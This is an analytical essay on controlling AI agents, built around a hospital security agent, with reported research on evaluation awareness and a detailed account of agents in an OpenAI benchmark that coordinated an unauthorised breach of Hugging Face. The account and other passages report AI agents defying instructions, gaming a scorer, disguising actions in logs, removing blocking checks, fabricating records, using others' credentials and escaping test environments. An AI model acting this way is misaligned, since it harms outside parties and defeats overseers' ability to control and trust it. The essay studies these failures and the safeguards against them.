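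How a company organised its agents also mattered. Under combined pressure, GPT-4o's compliance rate was 72.1% when it worked as a single agent and 38.5% when a coordinator divided the work among several. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent focused on its own part and overlooked the rules for the whole job.

Other AI models generated the scenarios, and the tested models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current agents. More capable models didn't comply better in this test, though. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o under combined pressure, and Gemini 3 (28.4%) did worse than Gemini 2.5 (32.1%).

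Pressure doesn't affect every model so strongly. When Rhodes and Singer moved from direct requests to adversarial ones, GPT-4o's compliance score fell by 21 points, while the scores of the two Claude models did not fall. However, they applied pressure only within a single request, which may have been easy for the Claude models to resist.

Better evidence also helps an agent follow its rules. In one *PolicyGuide* test, customers lied about what they were entitled to and obtained a forbidden change in 20% of attempts with no guard, 12.5% with the guard on single actions, and 8.7% with the guided workflow. The guided agent had to confirm each condition from the company's records, so a customer's word was not enough. The hospital could likewise make its agent look up whether server 12 serves patients instead of accepting a claim in a message.

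### Compliance that holds only under test

A compliance rate from a test is useful only if the model behaves the same way in use. Models can recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly.

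The possible effect on a compliance rate is easy to calculate. Suppose a model always follows the rules when it recognises a test. If *m* is the violation rate measured in testing and *a* is the share of tests it recognises, its violation rate when it recognises nothing is

*m* / (1 − *a*).

A measured rate of 1% would then mean 1.02% in use if the model recognised 2% of the tests, and 1.26% if it recognised 20.6%. This error is small, but it grows quickly as the model recognises more of the tests.

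Models are now often much more aware that they are being tested. An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November 2026, tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real coding sessions. According to Infobae, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. If a model mentioned being tested in 83.7% of test cases and broke rules only in the rest, a measured violation rate of 1% would mean a rate of 6.1% in those remaining cases.

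The models in that study did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, probably because many guessed wrongly what the test was for. Models that realised they were supposed to respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist prompt injection succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated genuine warnings as an attacker's text. The test matched the real sessions only roughly, and six models is a small sample, but the result shows that evaluation awareness can make a measured compliance rate too low as well as too high.

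Other evidence is more worrying. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

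Researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar in India found a similar effect in ten mostly older models (Fadelli, *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*). The models faced everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when told that someone might monitor their answers.

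Developers have tried to address this with another rule. Claude's constitution asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is testing it. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an Anthropic audit in which awareness of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, so a reader can't use the 43% to correct a compliance rate.

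Counting how often models mention being tested can't show how often they recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%, but spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that looked only at spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

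Examining a model's internal activity is not yet a reliable alternative. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that internal activity in six openly available models distinguished tests from ordinary conversations better than chance, but hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried could reliably detect this recognition from the model's internal activity.

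Operators can rely less on staged tests by checking how agents behave in real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment, as well as adversarial audits that search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user.

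Access controls are easier to test than rules that depend on the model's cooperation, because the test involves no model that could recognise it. Hospital staff can send the network a command to disconnect server 12 without the nurse's consent and see whether it goes through.

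## Delegated control: systems that act without waiting for orders

Access controls can block disconnections that break the hospital's rules, but under delegated control the agent decides when a permitted disconnection is a good idea. The analyst doesn't write an order or approve a request, so her control depends on which powers the hospital gave the agent beforehand, whether she can withdraw them in time, and what she can find out afterwards.

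### Two senses of delegation

In the strong sense of delegated control, the system decides what is good for people, as when a car stops at the gym without its passenger asking. Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition includes no way for the passenger to end the arrangement. If she tells the car to skip the gym, it may treat her objection as further evidence that she needs the exercise. Uuk and colleagues argue that handing over all decisions like this would be a loss of control, because the system would no longer follow human commands or intentions.

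In the ordinary sense of delegated control, an operator grants a system certain powers for a purpose and can take them back. Yampolskiy's collected statements about the control problem include one that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The hospital might let its agent isolate infected office computers overnight. The agent decides which computers to isolate and when, but the hospital chose the purpose and can revoke the agent's credentials in the morning.

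Ordinary delegation comes closer to the strong sense when the agent's purpose is vague. The analyst can check a log to see whether the agent contained an intruder, but an agent told to "keep the hospital safe" has to decide what safety requires, and it might lock out a surgeon who reuses old passwords. The hospital could still revoke the agent's powers, but until then the agent would be acting on its own view of what the hospital needs.

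*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists comprehension, alongside instruction and control, as something people need to delegate well. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. It matters most under delegated control, because an operator who gives no orders has to predict the system's behaviour when she grants its powers.

### Before, during and after the act

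People can control a delegated system at three points. Before it acts, they write a mandate that sets its purpose, its powers, the date those powers expire and when it must hand a matter back to them. While it acts, they can intervene. Afterwards, they can examine what it did, hold somebody responsible and change the mandate. Hospitals already control outside contractors in much the same way.

Intervention is least effective when the agent works faster than its operator. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a person needs time for each step. If the agent isolates one machine per second and the analyst takes five minutes to notice, understand and stop it, 300 machines will be offline by then, and 150 would be offline even if she were twice as fast.

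The mandate can limit the damage however fast the agent acts. If the agent may isolate only three machines before a person confirms that it should continue, a mistake affects at most three. But an intruder who is on ten machines then keeps seven of them until somebody answers. The hospital can also have software intervene instead of the analyst, but then it has delegated the intervention too, and must decide what that software may stop.

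People can establish who is accountable the next morning, but only if the agent can't edit the record and each action can be traced to the person who granted the power to take it. If the analyst was asleep when the agent cut off a ward, the manager who approved the mandate should answer for it. Because accountability can't undo harm, powers to do permanent harm need a person's consent each time they are used, or should be left out of a fast agent's mandate.

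### Passing powers down a chain

An agent often splits a large job among helpers, which may start helpers of their own. The basic rule is that each agent should pass on no more power than it holds. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, spell this out for a grant with five parts: a goal, a phase of the work, a set of resources *R*, a set of permitted kinds of effect *E*, and a budget of τ actions. A helper's goal and phase must fall within its parent's, and its other limits must satisfy

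*R*′ ⊆ *R*, *E*′ ⊆ *E* and τ′ ≤ τ.

If the hospital's agent may isolate up to ten office computers on two floors, it can let a helper isolate five on one floor. It can't let the helper isolate computers on a third floor or delete files. The agent also has to divide its limit of ten among its helpers. Otherwise they could together exceed it, as the two purchasing agents did when each bought one item.

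The rule doesn't prevent agents from combining powers that the hospital meant to keep apart. Suppose that after the fault report leaks a patient record, the hospital splits the job between one agent that may only read patient records and another that may only email suppliers. The records agent still includes a patient's name in its summary of the fault, and the mail agent forwards the summary to the server's manufacturer.

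The records agent passed on information but no permissions, and the mail agent sent an email of a kind it was allowed to send. Together they disclosed something that neither could have disclosed alone. A check that tracks what each agent has read would also miss this, because the mail agent never opened a record. The hospital has to keep its labels attached to patient data when one agent passes it to another, or limit the records agent's messages to a few fixed fields. If it runs 20 agents that can all message one another, it has to consider 190 pairs, as well as every longer route between them.

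With authenticated delegation, each request carries a digitally signed record of who delegated the task, to which agent and within what limits, so the network can check the chain of delegation before it acts. The hospital's network could then reject a helper that falsely claimed to act for the analyst. However, authentication doesn't stop the leak, because both agents are genuine, and it doesn't reveal whether an attacker deceived the agent that issued a signed request.

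### Authority earned under a fixed ceiling

A mandate can also become unsuitable because the agent changes. Agents increasingly store memories, acquire tools and rewrite their own procedures, so an agent may be using powers that the hospital granted to a rather different system. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that should prompt an operator to review a grant. The table applies them to the hospital.

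| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The supplier replaces the underlying model | Evaluate the agent again |
| Capability | The agent gains a tool that can wipe disks | Recalculate which powers it should have |
| Delegation | The agent starts a helper | Give the helper narrower powers, tied to its part of the job |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from investigating to disconnecting | Require permission to enter the new phase |
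| Trust context | The agent saves text from a stranger's email as a lasting instruction | Track where the text came from and review it before serious actions |
| Enforcement | Somebody switches off a log or an approval check | Stop until someone outside the agent's control restores it |

Zhang and Zhang propose that the operator fix two limits when she grants the powers. One is a ceiling *B*, the set of all effects the agent may ever have under this grant. The other is a list of the changes that the grant can survive. If any other change occurs, the monitor suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would be harmless. Below the ceiling, the agent can lose powers at any time and gain them by meeting conditions that the operator has set. If it proposes to use the powers *P*<sup>prop</sup>, it receives

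*P* = *P*<sup>prop</sup> ∩ *B*,

meaning only those proposed powers that are also under the ceiling. To raise the ceiling, the operator has to issue a new grant.

The hospital could first let its agent block accounts, then let it isolate office computers as well if it performed reliably. Disconnecting Server 12 would stay above the ceiling, so the agent could never gain that power, however well it performed.

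A record without mistakes is weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. If the agent makes 50 blocks without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 6%, because an agent that errs that often has about a 5% chance of making 50 correct blocks in a row. To rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the hospital would need about 3,000 blocks without a mistake. Neither record would show how the agent behaves when somebody attacks it.

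An agent may also produce the evidence for its own promotion, for instance by reporting that its blocks were correct. An attacker who controls the agent could then fake that evidence and raise its powers to the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang treat the ceiling as the only security guarantee unless some of the evidence comes from a source the agent cannot tamper with, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature. The hospital should set the ceiling on the assumption that an attacker will one day hold every power it allows.

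Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's effects can't exceed the ceilings users have set, even if the agent changes. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the monitor, that the monitor never underestimates what an action will do, that delegated powers stay under a ceiling, and that the agent can't alter the monitor. It doesn't cover information flowing between separately permitted actions, so the two hospital agents could still leak the record.

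The proposal has not yet been tested empirically. Zhang and Zhang suggest a first study measure how often old grants persist after a change, how often a changed agent exceeds its original limits, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to reauthorise the agent. The results would matter a lot for a hospital, where an agent that suspended itself at every software update would be of little use at night.

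### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI set up a chain of delegation that nobody had authorised. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. It launched tens of thousands of agents, meant to keep them isolated from each other, and told each one to use only one specified weakness in its target. Many of the tasks were impossible under that restriction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves came from those 198.

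In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both independent research organisations. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a service all the agents used, and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

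On 9 July, a second agent with the same task and a larger computing budget took over the first one's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. It also had some agents recruit others for experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks but would produce information for the group.

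The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted private data from one of the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined in, and about 700 took part in the attack overall.

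According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6-Sol. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

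### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, although Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers to the test. Learning about the scorer was the primary motive for about 60% of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are uncertain because another AI model classified the motives, the investigators had no time to check its work carefully, and the two motives often overlapped.

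OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. It also says that most of the agents already had the correct answer, which fits METR's reading better. On either account, the attack was pointless because the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It took the message as authorisation and went ahead. Another agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when a peer vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between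 three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

The agents invented a form of authenticated delegation. After one of them accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 published keys that others could use to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Checking would have shown only that the message came from the agent that had claimed a particular name. Nobody entitled to grant access to Hugging Face had signed anything, so even a genuine "GO" did not authorize access.

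OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation, and adopted goals from other agents. It believes the communication grew out of training agents to work together. The persistence also points to a gap in the mandate, since training and instructions gave an agent with an impossible task little reason to stop and report the problem.

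Only part of this was delegated control. OpenAI had let the agents choose the steps within each task, and they used that freedom when they investigated their targets. They went beyond the task when they attacked an outside company. Explicit control failed when they ignored the instruction to use one specified weakness, and implicit control failed when they broke into systems nobody had told them to touch. The assignments they gave one another were delegation only in appearance, because the coordinating agent had no authority over Hugging Face to pass on. The agents were pursuing a test score and one another's success, not their view of what was good for people, so this was not delegation in the strong sense either.

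The investigation also had limits. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had disguised some of their actions in the record. The disguises that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't be sure they found them all.

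### Defending a network without waiting for people

The attackers reached much of Hugging Face's infrastructure about a day after first accessing private data, but OpenAI did not notice until 19 July. Delays like this are the main argument for autonomous cyber defence, in which software detects and contains an intrusion without waiting for a person. A mail filter that quarantines suspicious attachments is a simple example. The hospital's agent goes further because it can isolate machines that people are using.

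OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had since improved the monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so they might do worse against an attack that looks different.

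An earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, a judgment that more detection would not have corrected.

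For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It wants software to eventually shut down severe cases automatically. Even in 30 minutes, these agents would have exchanged about 290 more messages and files at their average rate over the five days.

Automatic checks at both companies blocked some of the agents' individual actions, but the agents often then looked for another way to take the next step. Blocking single actions may therefore slow a persistent attacker without removing it.

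A defender that acts alone also acts on its false alarms. For example, the hospital's agent might examine 10,000 connections a day, of which one is hostile. If it catches 99% of hostile connections and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, it would cut off about one intruder and ten innocent users on an average day, so about ten in eleven of its disconnections would be mistakes. An attacker could cause more of these mistakes by making healthy machines look infected.

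OpenAI's post omits how many harmless runs its monitors would have stopped, and a hospital would need that number as much as the detection rate. Without it, the hospital can still match the agent's powers to the harm a mistake could cause. It could let the agent block an office computer's outside connections for 15 minutes on a weak suspicion, because the worst likely result is a short interruption to someone's work. Cutting off a clinical machine should require much stronger evidence or a person's consent.

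### Handing over decisions nobody can check

A hospital that can't keep up with attackers has good reason to delegate more of its defense to an AI agent each year. In the first year, an analyst approves every disconnection from the network before the agent carries it out. In the second, she watches while the agent acts, and comes to rely on it because it is usually right. By the fourth, she has left, and her replacement has never contained an intrusion by hand. The hospital can still revoke the agent's credentials, but it no longer has anyone who can tell when to do so or take over the work afterwards.

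People may hand important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or strong trust, and the decisions can become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively. According to Uuk and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report calls this passive loss of control. It can happen even if the systems don't resist human control. Uuk and colleagues left this route out of their review of the evidence, so their verdict of "weakly plausible" doesn't apply to it.

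The same process could affect whole societies. Chin and colleagues summarise work by Kulveit and colleagues on how economies, cultures and states could gradually stop serving human preferences as AI takes over more of what people do in them. People would lose any meaningful ability to command resources or influence outcomes, even though no AI system had seized power. This is an argument about incentives, not a measured trend, and it is hard to test because each step may look like a sensible improvement to the people who take it.

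Wijk and colleagues encountered a small version of the problem while investigating the attack. They had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators can't rule out that the model misled them, but they say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without it. A reasonable decision to delegate can therefore leave people with conclusions they can't fully check.

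Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes limits that operators can set without first settling what a model is capable of or inclined to do. They cover three things:

- **Deployment context** is where and for what people use the system. Operators should decide whether the setting is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to other systems.
- **Affordances** are the actions that the system's tools and surroundings make possible. Operators should ask whether the task needs each one and what harm it could enable.
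- **Permissions** are what the system may do with those affordances. Operators should grant the minimum that the task requires, and weigh any reduction in human oversight against its benefits.

A ward full of monitored patients is a high-stakes context for the hospital. A connection to the ward's servers is an affordance, which the agent may not need if its job is to protect office computers. If the agent does need the connection, the hospital can permit it to read the servers' status but not to disconnect them.

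Apollo Research warns that economic and strategic pressure will push operators to relax these limits over time. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has, or could obtain, enough capability and access for a single malfunction to cause a disaster. People might create this state by deliberately giving systems more access, as in the hospital's gradual handover. A system might also expand its own access, as OpenAI's agents did in a limited way when they gained internet access that the company had not given them. Permissions therefore limit a capable agent only as far as other software can enforce them.

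Once a society is in that state, safety depends on the malfunction never happening, and Apollo Research doubts that anyone could credibly guarantee this. Even a 1% chance each year would add up to 26% over 30 years. Apollo Research recommends avoiding or delaying such a state, even if this means giving up some deployments, and preparing layered defences and emergency plans in case it arrives anyway. The hospital could begin by switching off its agent for one shift a month to test whether its staff can still defend the network themselves.

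## The argument that no form gives both control and safety

A hospital that switches off its agent for one shift a month accepts weaker protection during that shift so that its staff can still take over. Yampolskiy argues that every form of control involves a similar trade-off, and that none gives people both control and safety. He concludes that people can't fully control advanced AI. If he is right, better engineering can change where each form fails but can't eliminate the failures.

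### The premises

He sets out the argument most briefly in an article for general readers, Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that obeys orders literally is unsafe, because people make mistakes and sometimes mean harm.
2. Nobody can obey some orders, so even literal obedience doesn't give complete control.
3. A system that decides for itself what is best for people leaves them without control, and leaves them unsafe if its values differ from theirs.
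4. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes. They trade control against safety and guarantee neither.
5. Therefore, no form of control provides both.

He ends by claiming that "humanity can either be protected or respected, but not both".

Literal obedience can clearly be dangerous, since an agent that followed the analyst's order exactly would cut off a ward's monitors. But many orders, such as "Show me last night's log", are safe to follow literally. Literal obedience is unsafe when it is the policy for every order from everyone, and Yampolskiy's argument depends on treating it as such a policy.

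The argument leaves out compliant control but could easily be extended to it. A standing rule shifts control from the analyst to whoever wrote the rule, who may also have made a mistake.

### "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy argues that explicit control can't be complete by imagining an explicitly controlled AI system that is given the order "Disobey!" "If the AI obeys, it violates your order and becomes uncontrolled", he writes, and the same is true if it disobeys. He took the idea from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and from Kurt Gödel's use of self-reference to prove that some mathematical systems are incomplete. He distinguishes "Disobey!" from an order that is merely impossible, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because obeying "Disobey!" violates it.

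The paradox depends on what the order refers to. If the analyst means "disobey my next order", the agent can comply by doing the opposite of whatever she types next. The contradiction arises only if "Disobey!" refers to itself, because the agent then obeys the order exactly when it disobeys it, which is impossible. A clerk or a soldier would fail in the same way, so the paradox doesn't show that AI systems are harder to control than people.

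The operator also probably loses no control. Brcic and Yampolskiy define control as aiming at a desired state of the world, and no state would satisfy "Disobey!". Chin and colleagues exclude such cases by definition, because they require a goal to include at least one possible state of the world. A designer can handle the order by having the agent do nothing and report the problem whenever no action would satisfy an order. The analyst can then type a different order.

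The paradox does not show whether a system could obey every consistent order, which is what an operator needs to know. In practice, the more common problem is that two sensible orders conflict. For example, "cut off every infected machine" conflicts with "keep the ward's monitoring running" if server 12, which runs the monitoring, is infected. The system can resolve this without contradiction by following a ranking of orders or asking the analyst.

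Yampolskiy has conceded some of this. His survey with Brcic lists the uncontrollability of AI as proven, but describes the proof as "not rigorous" and holding "under degenerate conditions", meaning extreme special cases.

### Delegation that people can withdraw

Yampolskiy criticises a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to argue that delegation leaves people without control. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI should carry out what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, by Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen, calls present humanity H<sub>0</sub> and this improved version H<sub>10000000</sub>. The AI acts on the wishes of H<sub>10000000</sub>, so people alive now are not in control if they want something different. They are not safe either, because H<sub>10000000</sub> might even come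 to favour human extinction.

Another step in the argument is that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since otherwise it would not be very useful. This step is weak. A doctor and her patient can both want him to recover, and she is still useful because she knows more about medicine.

The criticism also doesn't apply to powers that people can take back. Chin and colleagues point out that control exists at different levels, and losing it at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. A hospital that runs an agent overnight gives up choosing which office computers go offline, but it can still decide whether to have such an agent.

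Revocation helps only if somebody notices the problem before the harm becomes permanent, and only if the agent can't restore its own powers. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during the attack on Hugging Face, but didn't notice the attack until it was over. A superintelligence might be able to prevent revocation, in which case Yampolskiy's premise would hold. Operators of existing systems have to test whether revocation works.

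### Whether the trade-off is fixed

Yampolskiy says least about the forms in between. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where von Wendt and Ellen's summary appeared, objected that it addresses two extremes and dismisses everything between them without showing that none of it can work. Linda Linsefors criticised the summary for highlighting some of the paper's weakest parts and underselling its survey of impossibility results from other fields. Yampolskiy does not seem to have replied to either of them there.

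The commenter's objection is fair, because a form of control that guarantees neither control nor safety may still provide a lot of both. Suppose the analyst gives 1,000 orders, of which 50 would do harm if the agent followed them literally. The table compares four imaginary agents.

| Agent | Harmful orders carried out | Harmless orders changed against her wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 50 | 0 |
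| Some common sense | 20 | 95 |
| The same common sense, set to be more cautious | 10 | 190 |
| Better common sense | 5 | 10 |

Making the agent more cautious increases safety but reduces control, as Yampolskiy describes. Improving its common sense reduces both kinds of error. Any one system still has this trade-off, but it is milder in a system that understands orders better.

Tests of real models have had mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in simulated office work but worse in the British AI Security Institute's simulation. Clearer orders also help. Astra went out of bounds far less often when the institute stated the limit on internet use more explicitly, which did not reduce the operator's control.

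Yampolskiy expects the trade-off to get worse as systems improve. He proposes that capability and control are a "conjugate pair", like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, where more of one means less of the other. In his account, a more capable system can do more to keep people safe, but it is also more autonomous, which makes people less safe if it is unfriendly. In his view, the best people can hope for is an equilibrium between the two. The comparison with physics is an analogy, because physicists can derive and calculate the limit on position and momentum, and nobody has done this for capability and control.

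Better understanding can't remove the conflict if the person really wants something harmful. If the analyst wants server 12 offline to hurt a patient, an agent that understands her perfectly must either help her or overrule her. If it overrules her, control may pass to someone else rather than disappear. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to a particular person or group. An agent that refuses the analyst because of a hospital rule takes control from her but leaves it with the hospital. Yampolskiy and colleagues similarly write that if a random user can control the system, "you are not controlling it".

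The argument is stronger for humanity as a whole than for a hospital, because a hospital can overrule an employee, but no larger group of people can overrule humanity if it collectively wants something disastrous.

### When control is worth having

How much a loss of control matters depends on whether the control was worth having. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, challenges the assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad. He argues that self-control is usually good but control over other people is not, with slavery as the extreme case, so some forms of control over AI might also be undesirable. Vacek replied that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI.

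A hospital's control over its own AI security agent resembles self-control, because it lets the hospital act on its own decisions and answer for them. But if the agent locks any account an analyst names, her control over it also gives her power over her colleagues. Requiring a second person to approve lockouts reduces her control. The hospital has little reason to regret this, though in Yampolskiy's argument it is a loss like any other.

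Vacek's standard is also much easier to meet than the one in many impossibility arguments. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as full predictability of an AI system's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. No employer has that much control over an employee either. One of Haider's five reasons is incomputability, which researchers have developed into the most rigorous argument against perfect control.

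### Checking a program for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can decide, for every other program and input, whether running that program on that input would harm people.

The proof relies on a result of Alan Turing's from 1936. No general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Now suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops. So

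the checker reports harm if and only if *T* stops on input *I*.

The checker would then solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so no such checker can exist. To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program, with the state of the world as the program's input.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the proof but disputes what follows from it. CSER, a centre at the University of Cambridge that studies existential risk, argues that engineers only have to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers could also design a highly capable system not to run arbitrary programs.

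Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but argue that a system restricted in this way could not deal with problems such as epidemics or climate change. Yampolskiy similarly claims in the journal version of his paper that "unrestricted intelligence cannot be controlled and restricted intelligence cannot outperform". Whether this is true depends on what the restriction covers, since a chess program that can make only legal moves still beats every human player.

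The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also concerns a checker that must block every harmful program and allow all others. A checker that also blocks anything it can't assess is possible. It will stop some harmless work, but that may be acceptable in a security-sensitive deployment.

The hospital can avoid most of the problem by checking the agent's commands instead of the agent itself. Suppose a small program between the agent and the network accepts only "block" and "unblock", for 200 office computers. A technician can test all 400 possible commands. If the agent has no other route to the network, it can't do anything else there, however intelligent it is. A passage that Yampolskiy quotes in the journal version describes such a filter as "marginally more feasible" than verifying the agent's reasoning.

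The test guarantees which commands get through, but not their effects. For example, one of the 200 computers may turn out to run the nurses' paging system. The passage Yampolskiy quotes raises this problem too, since linking actions to outcomes with certainty would require a complete model of the physical world. CSER also warns that a program whose behaviour is predictable in principle may be too complex to predict in practice.

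Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, in practice, any check will have an error rate that can be very small but never zero. Hospitals already accept this about drugs and surgery. They care about the size of the error rate, which the proof doesn't cover.

### What carries over to present systems

Yampolskiy deliberately argues about the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He accepts that people can fully control a simple, unchanging program that plays noughts and crosses, and leaves the cases in between to future work. He reasons that anyone who could control the hardest case could also control the easier ones. This is plausible, but a proof that nobody can control a superintelligence would not show that a hospital can't control its security agent.

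Some of his other arguments also depend on superintelligence. He sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. A controller would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it controls, and would then need a controller of its own, and so on without end. But revoking a credential doesn't take great intelligence, provided that the agent can't get around the revocation. A hospital can test today whether its agent can do so. Agents have already escaped from test environments, however, so the hospital should repeat the test whenever its agent becomes more capable.

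He warns that although a failure can show that a system is insecure, no test can show that it is secure in every situation, which is also true of existing agents. He also emphasises that people have to keep control as a system learns and changes. Keeping control is already a problem for a hospital whose supplier replaces the underlying model.

Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on those who claim that the control problem is solvable. This is a good rule for a hospital buying an agent, since the supplier should have to show that its controls work, but it is a weak argument for impossibility, because the lack of a known solution doesn't prove that none exists. He quotes Yudkowsky's point that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

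He also writes that when existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". That may be true of human extinction, but in a hospital, a change that reduces wrongful disconnections from ten a year to one is well worth making.

### Different forms for different actions

An operator can use different forms of control for different actions, but Yampolskiy compares the forms as though a system had to be under the same one all the time. Although each form works badly for some actions, there may be no action for which they all work badly.

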